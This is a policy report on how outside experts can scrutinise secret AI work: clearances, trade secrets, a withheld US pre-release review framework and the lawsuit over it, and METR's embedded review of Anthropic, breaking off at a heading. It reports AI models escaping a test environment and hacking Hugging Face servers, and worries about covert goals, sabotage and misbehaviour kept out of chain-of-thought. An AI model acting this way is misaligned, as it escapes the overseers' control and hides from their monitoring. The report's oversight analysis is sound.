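# How outside experts can be given a voice in secret and classified AI development

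## How AI work becomes secret and what outside experts can add

Governments and companies keep much of their work on artificial intelligence (AI) secret. Governments classify information, restricting access to it by law, when officials judge that its release would harm national security. Companies treat information as trade secrets, which the law protects because the owner keeps them confidential and gains commercially from doing so. Much of the most closely held work concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and includes decisions about whether a model is safe, what uses to allow and who may have it.

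Outside experts are people with relevant knowledge who neither work for the organization being examined nor depend on it for money. They are usually university researchers or staff of civil society groups. Outside experts have a voice in secret work when they can see the relevant evidence, give their view on it, and get a response from whoever makes the decision.

### Classification and clearance

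In the United States, the main rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, and the official must be able to describe the damage a leak would do. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, so military AI fits easily. Information is Confidential if the official expects a leak to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

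To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A clearance is an agency's finding, after a background check, that the person is eligible for access. The need-to-know requirement accounts for much of the exclusion. A physicist with a Top Secret clearance has no general right to read Top Secret papers, because whoever holds a paper must judge whether her task requires it. The order also requires agencies to establish that someone needs access before they begin the clearance process, so an academic cannot get cleared first and look for something to review afterwards.

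Getting a Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days in 2026, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision that follows, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers. Official figures have been lower, partly because they left out the slowest tenth of cases. With those cases excluded, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for the investigation in high-risk cases, which include Top Secret ones. Older figures are unreliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate, and that much of what Congress and the public received for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

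A few of the most senior officials can restrict work further by creating a special access program, which admits only a small number of the people who hold the right clearance. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the government's classification system, has a right of access to these programs, but for the most sensitive ones an agency head may limit that right to the office's director.

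The order does forbid officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Violations are hard to detect, because the order encourages internal challenges only from people already authorised to hold the information. An outsider can ask for a declassification review of a document, but has to do so without having read it.

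### Trade secrets and silos

No official has to approve a trade secret. The U.S. Code (2021) defines one as business, scientific, technical or engineering information of any form that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not generally know it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, adds as a separate test that the information must actually be secret. The statutory definition has no levels of secrecy, no date on which protection ends and no list of forbidden motives. Restraining competition is an improper reason to classify a document, but it is close to the purpose of a trade secret. The definition seems wide enough to cover a training method and probably also the results of an internal safety test, if a rival could profit from them.

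Reasonable measures usually begin with contracts. Employees and outside testers sign confidentiality agreements, and the testers' agreements can also settle what they may publish. Managers then divide the staff into silos. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, drawing on a July 2025 Financial Times report, described a practice called "information tenting", which limited OpenAI's employees to the projects they had specific permission to access. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reported that while the company was developing its o1 model, only staff with that permission could discuss it in shared office space. Some found the rule almost unworkable, and OpenAI later refined it. Information tenting is a form of need-to-know restriction, so an outsider who interviews a company's employees may be talking to people who have not seen the evidence either.

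### Where the two kinds of secrecy overlap

Companies built the leading AI models for commercial sale, and the US military now runs them on classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon had shifted about 90 percent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies. The move arose from a dispute in which Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two sides were still in court over that designation in September.

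Lawyers, ethicists and engineers outside both bodies have plenty to say about these questions, but they had little information to work from. The military's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI became public only through a lawsuit, as *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) recounted. The records showed that the military wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). A refusal is when a model declines to carry out a request, so the phrase bears directly on how much of a company's safety training remains in military use.

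When the military uses a company's model, trade secrecy covers how the company built it and classification covers what the military does with it. An expert with a clearance may have no right to see the company's training data, and an evaluator embedded in the company may know nothing about the missions. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly an employee's access, as METR's staff have done at Anthropic. The government has also begun to classify the testing of commercial models. The American Bazaar reported that, under a June 2026 executive order, a classified benchmarking process determines which models count as "covered" by a voluntary scheme that gives the government access for up to 30 days before release.

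### The gap between internal and public models

A company can also keep an entire model to itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, uses the term "internal deployment" for making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Every commercial model goes through such a phase. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that the models behind the main chatbots each spent months inside the company before release, and that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition.

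Some of that delay is useful time for safety testing, but Stix and colleagues worry about another incentive to hold models back. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a model that can do part of their work speeds up development of the next one. Selling that model gives competitors the same advantage. The leading company therefore has a reason to keep its best system internal, and that reason gets stronger as its lead grows. Stix and colleagues thought it likely that companies would use a growing number of systems only internally, and that some might never be released.

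They acknowledged that outsiders could verify very little. Companies might be using these systems with weak safeguards and little testing, but there was no public evidence either way. They worried that a model might covertly pursue its own aims while doing the company's research, and that a company might gather economic and political power before the rest of society noticed.

Estimates of how long the gap lasts are guesswork. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, estimated that a frontier capability exists for roughly three to nine months before it is announced. If he was about right, the public might well know about a new capability before an uncleared expert could advise the government on it. Even if the government decided to consult the expert on the day the capability appeared, the wait for Top Secret access would average eight months.

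### The case for scrutiny

Kokotajlo's guess comes from the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which contains the fullest argument for involving outsiders. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He expects the leaders of the first project that builds AGI to keep it secret for some months because they fear public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown. During those months, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously.

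Kokotajlo's argument depends mainly on the questions those people would have to decide, such as what to do if a system only appears to share its makers' aims, or if a safer design would take months longer and produce a weaker model. He compares this to Manhattan Project physicists having to work out whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists could calculate the risk, but no comparable theory predicts what goals a large neural network acquires in training, so the few people on the AI project would have more speculation to argue over. He thinks the most likely result is a dangerous system that the small group believes is safe.

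He gave OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, as one example of the few dozen. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had divided the team's work among other groups. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says OpenAI denied having disbanded it. Outsiders could not readily settle whether the team still existed, which rather supports his argument.

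Kokotajlo proposes commitments or regulations under which a company would publish its internal systems' best results on every capability that matters, once its models pass a set score. The company would also maintain a public safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering people, and invite comment on it. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without prior approval. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company still used internally, to attack it and study its behaviour. This is a very large version of structured access, in which chosen outsiders work with models, data or staff under agreed rules. He estimates the whole package would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem.

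Others who share Kokotajlo's diagnosis would disclose information to fewer people. Stix and colleagues recommend giving information on internal systems to cleared staff and relevant government agencies, and AI Frontiers proposes that the US government require companies to disclose information to the government. Neither plan would do much for academics without a government role. Kokotajlo's plan also has a weakness, which he partly acknowledges. The same tiny group would still make the decisions, and a company that invites comments on a safety case would not be committing to answer them.

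Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor at Dartmouth who had run a large industrial laboratory, argued that secrecy also protects what he called cherished errors. Ordinary errors can be corrected without embarrassing anyone powerful, but a cherished error is one that somebody powerful has reasons of prestige, politics or money to keep. In open science, critics who don't work for the person in error can attack it in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, rank settles the same dispute. Kantrowitz thought this effect was strong enough to make openness a military advantage in a long peacetime rivalry, even after accounting for what adversaries learn from it. He also thought outsiders who never get access could be useful, and proposed cheap unclassified research alongside secret programs to give public debate a body of knowledge to draw on.

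President Reagan's 1982 order banned classifying information to hide crimes or embarrassment. Kantrowitz read this list of banned purposes as a short guide to what secrecy can be used for. The 2009 order repeats the list almost word for word.

His evidence is thin, and he admitted that researchers like himself are biased towards publication. He allowed that secrecy can work for a short time in a crisis, while people still have the habits of open science, but claimed that corruption then spreads. That claim is doubtful, because private companies routinely develop products in secret, and many do it well for decades. The distinction between the two kinds of error still holds, though. A launch date that a chief executive has promised to investors may well be a cherished error.

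### The case for secrecy

The most obvious reason for secrecy is to prevent theft. According to AI Frontiers, a training run for a frontier model cost close to a billion dollars in 2025, so a foreign government could save a great deal by stealing the result, and it would gain most from a model that was not yet public. Defences against theft were modest. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, where level 5 should hold against the most capable attackers in the world. Accidental exposure is also a risk. In July 2025 a US government employee inadvertently exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

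Misuse is a separate worry, because internal models are the first to acquire skills useful for cyberattacks or for designing biological weapons. Each outside expert given access could also leak secrets, a risk governments have accepted for decades by having cleared scientists advise them on nuclear weapons.

A less obvious defence of secrecy is that it produces better ideas. Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, ask why security agencies that habitually withhold information from their own staff have produced such radical inventions. They answer with a mathematical model of a researcher and a manager. Testing a strange idea causes political damage, *k*, and deploying it causes further damage, *c*. Whoever authorises a step suffers all of its damage, while the other person suffers only a fraction, *x*. Let *v* be the value both expect from the project if a pilot study turns out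 well enough to win approval, and let *λ* be the chance that it does. Suppose also that nobody would deploy the idea untested, and that the two people are equally sensitive to political damage.

The manager would have to answer for both steps, so he orders a pilot only if *λ* is greater than *k*/(*v* − *c*). The researcher can run one secretly and leave him to bear most of the cost of deployment, so she goes ahead if *λ* is greater than *k*/(*v* − *xc*), a lower threshold. For illustration, if *v* = 10, *c* = 5, *k* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the manager requires a 40 percent chance of a good pilot and the researcher requires about 22 percent. Ideas that fall between the two figures are tried only where she can hide the pilot. The manager is happy with this and would choose not to watch her even if he could do so perfectly and at no cost, because knowing would oblige him either to take responsibility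 or to stop her.

Joseph and Poznansky test the model on two programs from the early Cold War. US Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles would not allow even a mock-up of a planned reconnaissance satellite without his approval. The plan's supporters arranged a sham cancellation and secretly restarted the work under the CIA, which led to CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. Similar freedom also produced MKULTRA, the CIA's search for methods of mind control, whose staff drugged people without their knowledge. The agency's director exempted the program's first $300,000 from financial controls. When an Army employee died in the weeks after MKULTRA staff secretly gave him LSD, the internal inquiry did not extend to the whole program.

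This case gives weaker support than it may seem to for keeping outside experts away from AI. The Air Force project was also classified, and openness towards its own managers held it up. The case therefore supports hiding early, doubtful work from one's superiors, but it provides almost no evidence on whether a reviewer with a clearance would have done harm. It is also an imperfect test, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 changed official opinion of satellites before CORONA was properly under way. In the model, moreover, the drawbacks of a pilot are mainly political. When a company is already using a powerful AI system on its own research, the danger may come from the pilot itself.

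Kokotajlo once accepted the rivalry argument but no longer does. He now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can and that China's government will find out what is going on whether or not the American public does. Stalin learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. Kokotajlo adds that most of the arguments in a safety case do not help anyone build a model faster.

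That deals with only one rival. Other American companies, and developers who release models for anyone to download, have no foreign intelligence service to rely on. They can learn from a published score that a line of research has paid off, and use the score to raise money to follow it. Access to the model itself allows distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. OpenAI tightened its security after accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this, on which DeepSeek had not commented. Monitoring would reduce the danger but not eliminate it, though ten thousand registered researchers are easier to watch than the general public. The dispute is over how much faster competitors would move, and Kokotajlo offers no figure, only his view that people exaggerate the harm. The risk of helping competitors is a reason against publishing scores and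 giving access to the model, but it hardly applies to the safety case, which a company could open to comment at the least risk.

### Five conditions for a real voice

Outside experts need five conditions to have a voice in secret AI development, and giving them access meets only some of these. Any one condition can fail even when the other four are met.

1. Access: the expert sees the evidence on which the decision rests. A senior GAO official stated in 2001, in a passage that Joseph and Poznansky quote, that the office could not see certain CIA accounts and had not actively audited the agency since the early 1960s.
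2. Expertise: somebody in the process can judge that evidence. Kokotajlo foresees a president who cannot assess a safety case himself and who keeps specialists out because each is a possible leak.
3. Independence: the expert loses nothing by disagreeing. Kantrowitz described insiders whose chief source of power was their access to secrets, and who could hardly be neutral about the system that supplied it.
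4. Freedom to publish: the expert can tell others what the evidence shows, apart from genuine secrets. In the 1980s the US government classified research on how an enemy might defeat its planned missile defences, for instance with decoy warheads, and by Kantrowitz's account the public debate sank into a contest between authorities with conflicting readings of secret information.
5. A duty to respond: the decision-maker has to answer, and within a set time. The federal panel that hears appeals over classification had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) attributes over half of them to agencies that missed their own deadlines for a reply.

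## The unpublished United States rules for reviewing AI models before release

Since August 2026 the US government has had seven pages of written rules for examining the most capable new AI models before their makers release them. Officials have gone over the rules with selected AI companies but refuse to publish them, so outside experts must find out how the reviews work before they can assess them. Senators and campaign groups have asked by letter, and one nonprofit has gone to court.

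### What the president ordered

President Trump called for the rules in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. He gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a benchmarking process and a framework for dealing with AI developers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process.

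Benchmarking here means testing how good AI models are at cyber operations. Officials use the tests to set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which is the order's only provision for involving outside experts. The order creates no advisory committee of the kind that must normally meet in public.

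The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. Industry representatives had argued that a longer period in an earlier draft would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, so companies evidently knew some of what the draft contained. The Next Web described the change as a move from a mandatory 90-day review to a voluntary 30-day window.

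Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by the nonprofit that sued to obtain the rules, argues from the order's wording that the framework is unclassified. The wording gives some support to that claim but doesn't settle the matter, because an official with classification power under the 2009 order on classified information could classify any part of the framework that met that order's tests.

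The government began restricting models well before the framework was ready. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to a letter from five senators published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). Officials did not disclose their security concern at the time. The senators wrote that it had later been described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, but did not say who had described it that way. The department restored Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. After talks with the administration, OpenAI also held back GPT-5.6 from the public until 9 July.

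### Who saw the framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official added that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone" (Protect Democracy, *Complaint*, 2026). White House staff went over the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, and *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) adds Google.

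Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that during the 30 days a company would have to limit its own employees' access to the model. The model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and officials from several parts of the administration would review it. Axios also reported that the framework covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could pose a risk to national security, but does not clearly define either part of that definition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt, although Mitchell reported that officials were considering whether to include them.

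According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), uninvited companies, policymakers, researchers and allied governments had to guess at the rest. The secrecy has practical consequences for people who test models independently. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent evaluators published a detailed account of this in August, but they could not find out whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said more broadly that if companies were building harmful capabilities that governments then used, "we wouldn't know".

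Outsiders may also have lost an existing source of information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, used to publish some of its evaluations, including two critical of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the unit, and later accounts said it had been told to stop publishing its assessments. In August, CAISI's founding director, Jake Taylor, argued for public, standardised testing tools because he thought the value of trusted, independent standards outweighed any risk from disclosing them.

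### Letters

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about CAISI on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued, largely on competitive grounds, that published tests help American researchers build better ones and that businesses had learned from them about security flaws in Chinese models.

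The five senators who described the Anthropic episode, all Democrats, wrote on 3 August with nine questions, including what standards the government used, which laws it relied on and how a company could contest a restriction. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and under what legal authority. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that unpredictable restrictions would themselves damage security, because customers who could not rely on American models would turn to Chinese ones.

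A coalition of 28 groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology followed on 9 September. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They asked the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that it might have good reason to withhold some portions. They also warned that sharing rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

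The Next Web objected that the coalition had not engaged with the main argument for secrecy, which is that publishing the framework would show adversaries what the government does and doesn't check. This is a little harsh, since the coalition had conceded the point in general terms. But the groups never tried to say which pages would be dangerous to publish, and they could hardly have done so without seeing them. Recipients of such letters have no legal duty to answer, and the day after the groups wrote, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

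### The freedom of information suit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) does require federal agencies to answer anyone who asks for their records, normally within 20 working days. An agency may withhold only what falls under one of nine exemptions, and it must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. A requester can sue over a refusal. The judge then considers the matter afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and puts the burden of proof on the agency, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case.

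Agencies often miss the deadlines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reported that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple one.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) to four bodies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. The group asked for the framework's full text, the names of the companies involved, and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for the classified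 benchmarks and thresholds.

It also asked the agencies for faster processing, which the law requires when a requester whose main work is informing the public shows an urgent need to do so. Agencies must decide within ten days whether to grant this, but El-Mallawany (2026) reported in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* that ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not acknowledge the requests. The science office said it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked her to paste the text into an email.

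Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for an injunction forcing the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month. To show urgency, it had to establish that the subject was pressing for the public, that delay would harm a significant interest, and that the records concerned federal activity. Its best argument was about delay, because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months and officials would have applied the unseen rules to several more of them by the time an ordinary lawsuit ended.

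The two sides reached an agreement in September, and on 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce the key documents despite the agreement. On 30 October ONCD, answering for all four bodies, said that it was withholding all 30 records it had found and could not separate out any passage for release.

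ONCD's letter came with a Vaughn index, an itemised list in which an agency describes each withheld record and gives its reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) set out the entries, which total 60 pages.

| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
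| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Outsiders still learned a few things from this. Officials were approving trusted partners five weeks before the date on the framework meant to govern the practice. When asked for the legal authority, they pointed to a draft written nine days before the president signed the order and named no finished legal opinion. They listed nothing on the terms of GOLD EAGLE.

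### How strong the exemptions are

The government has stronger reasons for secrecy than its unnamed official gave. The trusted partners hold unreleased models that are unusually good at hacking, so a foreign intelligence service could use a list of their names to decide whom to break into first. The framework apparently covers how companies store these models and log access to them, and those details would help someone trying to steal the models. Companies hand over their customer lists voluntarily and might stop if the government published them. Facts that are harmless individually can also be revealing together, and the 2009 order allows officials to classify a compilation for that reason.

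Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. ONCD claimed it for the framework and for the messages about partners, predicting "grave damage to national security" if they were released. That phrase does not match the 2009 order's wording for any of the three levels of classification, though this may only be loose drafting. The official's remark on 3 August is a harder problem, because its natural reading is that the framework was unclassified. If the framework was classified by then, everyone who read it at the next day's meeting needed a clearance, unless staff showed the companies only an unclassified version. Officials could also have classified it afterwards. The 2009 order permits this even after a FOIA request, provided a senior official directs it document by document. A judge would want to know who classified the framework and when.

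Exemption 3 covers information that some other law requires agencies to withhold. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields warnings of cyber threats and descriptions of defences that companies share with the government. The framework, however, went from the government to companies. The government could argue that its storage and logging rules are defensive measures, but it is hard to see how that argument would cover the length of a review.

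Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, fits the messages about trusted partners well. ONCD says officials chose the partners from confidential customer lists, and companies normally keep such lists private. But the exemption applies only to information obtained from outside the government, and the decision to approve a partner is the government's own. Officials could perhaps release the number of partners, or their industries, without identifying a customer.

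Exemption 5 protects internal communications that would be privileged in a lawsuit, including communications with the president, legal advice and discussion before a decision. It is strongest for the draft executive order, which involved exchanges with the government's lawyers. It looks much weaker for the framework, because courts have long refused to treat a rule that an agency has adopted and applies as discussion before a decision, and because officials had discussed the framework with companies that have their own interests in it. Presidential privilege can protect finished documents, so the government's best argument is probably that the framework is part of the president's own communications and that only a few people saw it.

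Together, these arguments make a respectable case for hiding the partners' names and some of the security instructions, but not all seven pages. The judge can read the pages in private and order partial release, although judges usually give great weight to officials' predictions of harm to national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

A requester can instead ask for a declassification review under the 2009 order. The agency must then consider whether the document still needs to be classified, and a refusal can be appealed to the federal panel that has more than 1,200 cases waiting. This would not have helped Protect Democracy much, because a review is not available while the same information is the subject of a lawsuit, and even if the document were declassified, the agency could still withhold it under the other exemptions.

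### Publishing the threshold and hiding the test

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some technical details should stay secret. She asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how to contest a decision and what the public will hear about it.

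Very little of this is public. The public record includes a 30-day limit, but not when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out. De Mooy would make release the default at that point, unless officials invoked a specific law and gave their reasons. When she wrote in August, roughly 100 organisations had early access, under unpublished criteria. The order creates no right that a developer could enforce in court, and it is not known whether the framework offers an appeal. She would require a written explanation, an appeal to another authority, and annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were. Publishing a figure such as the average review time is unlikely to help hackers.

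It is harder to decide whether to disclose what makes a model covered, because the answer might help someone evade the review. De Mooy points to export control as a precedent. For decades the government has published the encryption key length or computing performance at which its rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Exporters could work out their obligations without learning how the government tested anything. She suggests that AI developers should likewise get a public initial screen, based on computing power or capabilities, followed by classified tests.

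The comparison has limits. A manufacturer can measure a key or a chip before selling it, but nobody knows how well a model can hack until someone tests it. A published threshold such as "can break into a defended network unaided" would not help a developer much if they did not know what the NSA counted as a defended network. The amount of computing used in training is easier to measure in advance. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's is 10²⁵. But De Mooy acknowledges that developers can stay just below such a line, use better methods to get more from the same computing, or add dangerous skills with little extra computing after the main training run.

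There is also a good reason to hide the test questions that has little to do with foreign spies. A developer who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, which would make the score meaningless. This does not justify hiding the categories of capability that concern the government, the evidence it requires or the steps that follow a positive result. All of these could be public even if no single number proved suitable as a threshold.

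### Whether the framework is really voluntary

If companies are free to ignore the framework, its secrecy matters less, because nobody has to obey a rule they cannot read. The president's order rules out mandatory licensing, but commentators with quite different politics think he has created a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in June, pointing to the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) took the same view.

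The June episodes are good evidence of what the government can do to a company, but they came before the framework, so they are not evidence of how officials apply it. A company might also volunteer for its own reasons, such as to tell customers that its model passed. Still, an executive who has watched a competitor lose its two best models in ninety minutes is unlikely to see the invitation as purely friendly. De Mooy thinks the companies have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. This kind of pressure gives outside experts less to examine than a formal licence would, because a licensing agency normally has to publish its rules and defend its decisions in court.

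### What the next Congress could compel

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which will let them issue subpoenas through committees. The five senators who wrote in August could only ask for information, but a committee could demand the framework, the list of partners and any legal opinion, and question officials under oath. Agencies could not use the FOIA exemptions to refuse, because the Act gives them no authority to withhold information from Congress. Classification would not be a barrier either, since members can read classified documents by virtue of their office and committees can meet in closed session.

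The White House could still claim executive privilege, which can lead to a court fight lasting years. It might be quicker for Congress to subpoena the companies. A company that kept a copy of the framework could not itself claim executive privilege, and trade secrecy is generally no defence against a congressional subpoena. The administration might try to intervene, but it would have to explain why Congress could not see rules that the administration had discussed with Nvidia.

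Congress could also attach conditions to money or to laws the administration wants. GOLD EAGLE depends on the legal protections of the 2015 cybersecurity Act, and a senior official has said that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if they were not renewed. Congress has been renewing them for months at a time, so the new majority may get a chance to demand publication in return for renewing them again, unless the outgoing Congress first passes the ten-year extension in the House's defence bill. A permanent duty to publish thresholds and results would need a statute, which requires the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Bills introduced in 2026 would require independent audits and reports to Congress on serious incidents, but any not passed by January will have to be reintroduced.

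None of this would automatically help academics or civil society groups, because a committee that obtained the framework could keep it private. Outside experts would benefit if committee members published the parts that were safe to release and called independent witnesses to discuss them, or if members got an answer to the senators' question about who may take part in the benchmarking.

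## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

A company can show its secret work to outside experts without an order from a court or Congress. The most developed example is Anthropic's arrangement with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, and by October 2026 six of its staff had access to the company similar to that of employees. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies for this work. But its access depends on agreements between the two organisations, so Anthropic decides what METR may see. Anthropic also keeps some control over what METR publishes, though how much has varied by project.

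### The first review

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report in which it argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team had both the complete draft and the version meant for the public, so it could read the passages Anthropic planned to redact. The team also had a critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds for dangerous autonomy.

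METR listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. For instance, it asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken a dangerous ability before testing. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence.

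The written questions had a greater effect. Models like Opus 4 write out a chain of thought, a record of their reasoning, before they answer. People can read it to catch bad intentions, unless training has taught the model to leave those out. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic could have discovered this on its own, but METR's question prompted it to look.

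An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might have learned some kinds of misbehaviour so thoroughly that it no longer needed to reason about them in writing, in which case Anthropic's tests could miss them. METR thought this unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

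Anthropic had also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which covered details of training and data filtering, differences between generations of models, and the state of internal research. METR considered how large the redactions were, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any of them mattered to a point in dispute. It judged them small and justified, but asked Anthropic to summarise one group, which concerned how much more capable Opus 4 could be than an earlier model, because METR's own agreement rested partly on those figures. The final report disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in computing used for training, but did not include the estimate, which METR could not directly verify.

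METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, but changed nothing. METR had only an informal understanding that the company would look for leaked secrets and leave the conclusions alone. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

### Four companies and a harsher review

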